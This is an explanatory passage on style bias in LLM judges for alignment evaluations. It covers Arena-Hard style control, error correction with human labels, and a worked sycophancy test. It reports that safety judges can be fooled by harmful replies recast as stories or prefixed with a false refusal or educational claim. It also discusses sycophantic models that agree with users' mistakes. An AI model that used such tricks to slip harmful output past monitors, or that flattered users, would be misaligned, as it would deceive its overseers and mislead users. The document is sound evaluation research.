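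A first attempt could use Sunkavalli's data, which include scores from 11 judges for 1,400 English essays, each also scored by two trained people. A researcher could compute the essays' dimension scores, use the human scores as the measure of quality, and estimate every judge's severity and tastes together. But the results might not carry over to chat answers, because students' essays lack their formatting and differ in register. A better test would use chat answers rewritten along each dimension, with every judge scoring every version.

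## Controlling for style in alignment evaluations

Adjusting for a judge's style preferences is worthwhile only if it makes the evaluation more accurate. In an alignment evaluation, the adjusted verdicts should agree more often with verified labels, such as careful human decisions about whether each answer is harmful. The evaluation should also better distinguish models known to differ, such as a model and a copy deliberately trained to flatter. The results should remain stable when only the style of the answers changes.

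A judge can be stable or confident and still be useless. One that passes every answer never changes its verdict, and one that always chooses the longer answer will clearly separate a wordy model from a terse one. Agreement with human labels therefore matters most, as long as the labelers don't share the judge's biases.

### Answers with known flaws

One way to get reliable labels is to put the flaws in on purpose. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways and corrected the results by hand. Some answers were accurate, some contained factual errors, and some were accurate but written in a learner's English. Each kind came in a version of about 100 words and another of about 50. People and models then compared the answers in pairs, which gave these Elo ratings:

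| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct facts, bad grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

GPT-4 rated long answers with minor errors 110 Elo points above short correct ones, which implies that the long answers would win about 65% of the time. The prompt asked for "level of detail", so some of this preference came from following instructions. GPT-4's preference for answers with major factual errors over those with bad grammar is harder to justify. Experts rated the answers with bad grammar 216 points higher than those with major factual errors, but their ratings are rough because they judged only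 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 and crowd workers for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This made GPT-4 considerably better at penalising factual errors but did little for the crowd workers, who mostly weren't checking facts. Separate ratings take little extra effort, so they are worth trying before any statistical adjustment.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, avoided judges altogether for their measure of alignment. Their SOS-Bench combines 19 benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following and safety, with 152,380 items that have known answers. They compared it with Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. The table shows how scores changed when three versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained on different example answers, also went through preference tuning:

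| Example answers | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

The directions of these changes are directly comparable but their sizes aren't, because Arena-Hard measures win rate and the other columns measure accuracy. Knowledge scores fell every time the judge's score rose, but all three models used the same preference data, so this is closer to one result than three independent ones.

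Feuer and colleagues asked four judges to rate style, correctness, safety, completeness and conciseness along with overall quality. Across models, the style rating had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall rating, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.727 for safety. The high correlation for style may not mean that style drove the overall rating, because the same judge gave both ratings, and a judge that rated an answer highly for its accuracy might well give it a high style rating too.

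In their more direct rewriting experiment, making one model's answers sarcastic cut its Arena-Hard score by 96%, and compressing them cut it by 63%. Changing one important fact in each answer cut the score by only 13%. However, the sarcasm ran through the whole answer, while the false fact might occupy a few words that the judge failed to check. A judge that misses errors needs more knowledge or a reference answer, and style control provides neither.

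SOS-Bench also measures honesty narrowly. Feuer and colleagues test knowledge because a model can't state a truth it hasn't learned. This misses cases where a model has the knowledge to recognize that a user's business plan is hopeless but praises it anyway.

### Safety judges

Safety judges decide whether an answer is harmful or which of two answers is safer. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 of them by adding an apology to the start of an answer and leaving the rest unchanged. A good judge would call the two versions a tie, but when GPT-4 Turbo compared them, the apologetic version's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 97 percentage points.

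The effect was much smaller in comparisons between different models. Adding apologies to all of one model's answers changed its win rate by at most 15 points, and making the answers wordier changed it by less than 2.5 points. Tests on pairs of nearly identical answers are therefore good at detecting a bias but exaggerate its effect on a ranking.

The judges that agreed most with people were not always the least sensitive to these additions. If most safe answers in the labelled data begin with an apology, a judge can agree with people just by recognising apologies. High agreement on ordinary answers therefore doesn't show that a judge can assess safety, so the labelled set also needs harmful answers that apologise and safe ones that don't.

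The apology in that experiment included a statement that the model couldn't respond, so it changed more than tone. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) separated changes in tone from changes in content in another paper called *Style Over Substance*. They took 600 stored replies, half harmful and half refusals, and added fixed sentences before or after the unchanged text. Some additions, such as a disclaimer, affected only tone, while others made a new claim, for instance that the model was refusing or that the material was for a course.

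Adding a false refusal to a reply changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", although its verdicts were inconsistent on only 0.5% of unaltered replies. The same addition changed 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. Llama Guard 4, a model built for moderation, changed 12.3% of its verdicts when the addition claimed an educational purpose, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b never exceeded its normal rate of inconsistency. Additions that affected only tone changed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. Most of the problem therefore came from judges treating a false claim as true, which is a failure to assess substance.

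As a judge, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its verdicts under the original instructions, but only 1.7% under a shorter version that asked only whether specific harmful content was present. The original instructions had told it to ignore tone, so that request alone was not enough. But a judge that called everything unsafe would be just as stable, so new instructions also need testing on harmless answers.

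The best evidence on register itself comes from *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025). A model rewrote 100 answers as bullet points, formal news or stories, and a person then relabelled them. The new labels almost always matched the old ones. The judge from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, missed 12% of the harmful originals but 36% of their story versions. WildGuard, another safety judge, missed 2% of the originals and 12% of the stories. Bullet points made little difference to either judge.

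Only 50 of the answers were harmful, so the 24-point increase represents 12 answers. Even so, the experiment is close to one designed around Biber's dimensions, since stories and news differ on several of them. Eiras and colleagues didn't compute dimension scores, so nobody knows which features affected the judges.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four safety judges were, on average, only slightly more accurate than chance when compared with 6,642 human labels. The sample was unusually hard because it contained only answers that another judge had already called harmful, and people agreed that only 22% of them were. The study suggests multiplying a reported rate of harmful answers by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people confirm. If a judge flags 40% of answers and people confirm half of those, the corrected rate is 20%. The corrected rate leaves out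 harm that the judge missed, and it is unfair to some models if the judge's precision varies with their style.

### Hedges and explanations

Honesty is harder to judge because the wording is often part of what the test measures. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing whether they were correct. The judges had a reference answer and only had to decide whether each answer matched it.

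| Judge | Correct answers accepted, plain | Correct answers accepted, hedged | Wrong answers rejected, plain | Wrong answers rejected, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |

When an answer was hedged, the smaller judge became much stricter and also worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Under the threshold model for pass-or-fail judges, hedging reduced the distance between correct and wrong answers from about 1.6 standard deviations to 1.1. Hedges didn't sway human judges and barely affected the larger model. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

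A single adjustment for hedging can't serve tests of both correctness and honesty. A judge should ignore hedging when scoring correctness but not when scoring honesty, because a wrong answer phrased as "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1930" is more honest than "It was certainly 1930".

Explanations raise a similar problem. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), judges saw the same image, question and answer with or without an explanation. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted their verdicts about as much as deliberately persuasive ones. Because an explanation makes claims, the remedy is to check those claims rather than adjust for style.

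### Style control in judge-scored benchmarks

Arena-Hard has a style-controlled version, described by Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. It adjusts for length and formatting in the same way as Chatbot Arena. To test it, Li and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B to answer in several ways:

| Request to the model | Ordinary score | Style-controlled score |
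|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| More detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Chatty tone | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| Markdown | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| No Markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Style control made the result more stable, narrowing the range of scores from 16.0 points to 6.8. But it also overcorrected. Asking for Markdown raised the model's ordinary score by only 0.4 points and lowered its adjusted score by 6.8. Without labels, there is no way to tell how much of the detailed answers' lead was deserved.

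Li and colleagues also measured separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. It fell slightly with style control, from 87.4% to 86.8%. Their measure of agreement with human votes gives a pair of models 1 point if both rankings have them in the same order with confidence, −1 if the orders conflict, and 0 if the order is uncertain in either ranking. The average over all pairs rose from 94.4% to 98.6%.

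The gain in agreement from 94.4% to 98.6% is less impressive than it looks, because the human ranking was also style-controlled. The 94.4% came from comparing an unadjusted benchmark with an adjusted leaderboard. When neither was adjusted, agreement on the same category of difficult English prompts was also 98.6%. Rank correlation did improve, from 96.7% with neither adjusted to 98.6% with both adjusted, but this is still agreement between two rankings adjusted for the same features.

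Such agreement can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a model's true quality is $Q = C + S$, where $C$ is the quality of its content and $S$ is the real help that its formatting gives readers. The two are independent and vary equally. Voters reward them correctly, but the judge gives formatting double weight:

$$H = C + S \qquad J = C + 2S$$

The judge's scores $J$ have a correlation of 0.95 with both the votes $H$ and true quality. If style control removes $S$ from both the scores and the votes, they agree perfectly, but the judge's correlation with true quality drops to 0.71. An evaluator who looked only at agreement with the adjusted votes would call this an improvement. Style control also failed to bring votes closer to capability benchmarks on Compar:IA.

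In *Decentralized Arena*, Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 66 models judge one another and adopted Chatbot Arena's style control. They report a correlation of 0.974 between their ranking and Chatbot Arena's. Their main experiments test the number of judges, the choice of questions and the weights on judges, but not style control, so its contribution is unclear.

Using many judges should cancel their individual preferences, but not a preference that most of them share. If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging 60 judges still leaves about 56% of a single judge's typical error. Yang and colleagues found that majority votes among LLM judges helped little for this reason. Decentralized Arena also gives more weight to judges with higher ratings. If the models share a preference for one style, those that write in it will rise in the ranking, and their judgments will then count for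 more.

### Adjusting for errors instead of style

Style control removes any advantage associated with style, whether or not the advantage is deserved. With verified labels, an evaluator can remove only the judge's mistakes. The procedure is as follows:

1. Decide what counts as passing, and have people label a sample of answers from every model without seeing the judge's verdicts. Include answers in which the usual style and the right verdict don't go together.
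2. Compute each answer's dimension scores, length and formatting.
3. Run a regression to find out whether style predicts the judge's errors.
4. Rewrite some answers in another style, have people check that the label still applies, and submit both versions to the judge more than once.
5. Use the judge's error rates to correct each model's score, and publish the raw and corrected scores together.

For the regression, let $v_i$ be 1 if the judge passes answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if people say that it should pass. $D_{i,d}$ is the answer's score on dimension $d$, and $F_{i,f}$ is its length or its amount of some kind of formatting:

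$$\ln \frac{P(v_i = 1)}{P(v_i = 0)} = \alpha + \beta\, y_i + \sum_d \delta_d D_{i,d} + \sum_f \gamma_f F_{i,f}$$

If $\delta_d$ is not zero, the judge treats answers with the same label differently according to their style. The evaluator can also add the products of $y_i$ and the dimension scores to the regression. These terms show whether some styles make it harder for the judge to tell good answers from bad ones, as hedges did for Llama 3 8B. With several judges, each needs its own severity term.

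To correct a score, divide the answers into styles. In style $s$, let $p_s$ be the share of all answers that the judge passes, $t_s$ the share of good answers that it passes, and $u_s$ the share of bad answers that it passes. The true share of good answers in that style is then

$$g_s = \frac{p_s - u_s}{t_s - u_s}$$

The model's corrected score is the average of $g_s$ over the styles it uses. If answers in one style really are worse, the corrected score still reflects that.

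### A sycophancy test

Suppose a test presents models with users who hold a mistaken belief and want the model to confirm it. A model passes if it corrects the mistake. One user rinses raw chicken to make it safe and asks whether that's right. The answer might be good or bad in either register:

| | Corrects the mistake | Goes along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Involved | I can see why you'd do that, but it won't make the chicken safer. It splashes bacteria around your sink. | You're right, and I'd keep doing it. It washes off the bacteria that'd make you ill. |
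| Informational | Rinsing raw chicken does not improve its safety. The splashing spreads bacteria around the sink. | Rinsing raw chicken is a sound precaution. The water removes the bacteria responsible for illness. |

People should write the labels, because LLM judges can be poor at reading social situations. Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, in a paper also called *Style over Substance*, found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash agreed with people only slightly more than chance when assessing conversations among several speakers.

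Now suppose the labels show that the judge takes friendliness for sycophancy. It passes 95% of the informational corrections but only 75% of the involved ones. It also passes 25% of the informational answers that go along with the mistake, and 5% of the involved ones. These numbers and the ones below are invented. With $D = 1$ for involved answers and 0 for informational ones, the regression gives

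$$\ln \frac{P(v = 1)}{P(v = 0)} = -1.10 + 4.04\,y - 1.85\,D$$

Among answers with the same label, the odds of passing are about one-sixth as high for an involved answer as for an informational one. Model A writes 80% of its answers in the involved style, and Model B writes 20%. The table shows two possible situations. In the first, Model A corrects users' mistakes 80% of the time in either style, and Model B corrects them 70% of the time. In the second, both models correct 60% of mistakes in the involved style and 90% in the informational style.

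| | Judge's raw pass rates | Comparison at equal style | Corrected rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style affects only the judge | A 65%, B 70% | A leads by 7 points | A 80%, B 70% |
| Involved answers really are more sycophantic | A 55%, B 80% | No difference | A 66%, B 84% |

In the first situation, the raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and both adjustments fix the order. In the second, comparing the models at equal style hides that Model A gives in to its users much more often. Correcting the judge's errors recovers the true rates in both situations. For example, the judge passes 61% of Model A's involved answers in the first situation, so the corrected rate is $(0.61 - 0.05)/(0.75 - 0.05) = 0.80$.

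The rewriting test shows whether style causes the errors. The evaluator rewrites involved corrections as informational ones and asks people whether the rewrites correct the mistake just as firmly. If the judge's pass rate rises from 75% to about 95%, style explains the gap. If it barely rises, the original involved answers probably had something else in common, such as weaker corrections, and a yes-or-no label is too crude.

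This correction requires many labels. With 100 labelled answers in each of the four groups, the estimate of 75% has a standard error of about 4 points. Labelling 400 random answers from Model A would estimate its pass rate with a standard error of about 2 points, without a judge. The judge becomes useful when there are many more answers or models to grade, but only if its error rates carry over to them. A new model may write in a style that the labelled sample doesn't contain, so it needs a small labelled sample of its own.

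Another sensible check is to include a model trained to agree with users and see whether the corrected scores separate it from the original more clearly than the raw scores do. In the first situation, the published results would include the raw rates of 65% and 70%, the corrected rates of 80% and 70% with their intervals, and the effect of rewriting on the judge's verdicts. For safety scores, Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend reporting the main result together with how often verdicts change under restyling. Developers who train on corrected scores also need to check whether other biases have grown, because suppressing one bias can strengthen another, an effect Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

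### When the style is the failure

Some stylistic features are themselves what an alignment test is looking for. Adjusting for them would make a bad model look better. The right choice depends on the test:

| Test | Keep in the score | Usually safe to adjust for |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Praise of the user, unearned agreement | Contractions, "you" |
| Honesty about uncertainty | "Certainly", "probably", admissions of ignorance | Headings, bold type |
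| Refusal of harmful requests | Whether the answer contains the harmful content | Apologies, moralising |
| Manipulation | Pressure, false urgency, appeals to guilt | List layout |

Arena's adjustment for positive tone helps stop flattery from winning votes. But it would be wrong for a sycophancy test, because it removes the difference between a model that flatters people and one that doesn't.

Biber's dimensions can cause the same problem less visibly. The first dimension includes hedges, possibility modals such as "might", and amplifiers such as "extremely", as well as contractions and pronouns. An evaluator who adjusts an honesty test for the whole dimension will remove part of the difference between a cautious model and an overconfident one. Leaving those features out of the dimension score and counting them separately solves this.

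Measuring honesty requires labels for whether each answer was correct as well as how confident it sounded, so counting hedges is not enough. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time, and one admits doubt mainly when it is wrong while the other always sounds certain. The first is more honest, but an adjustment that treated them as equally confident would score them the same.
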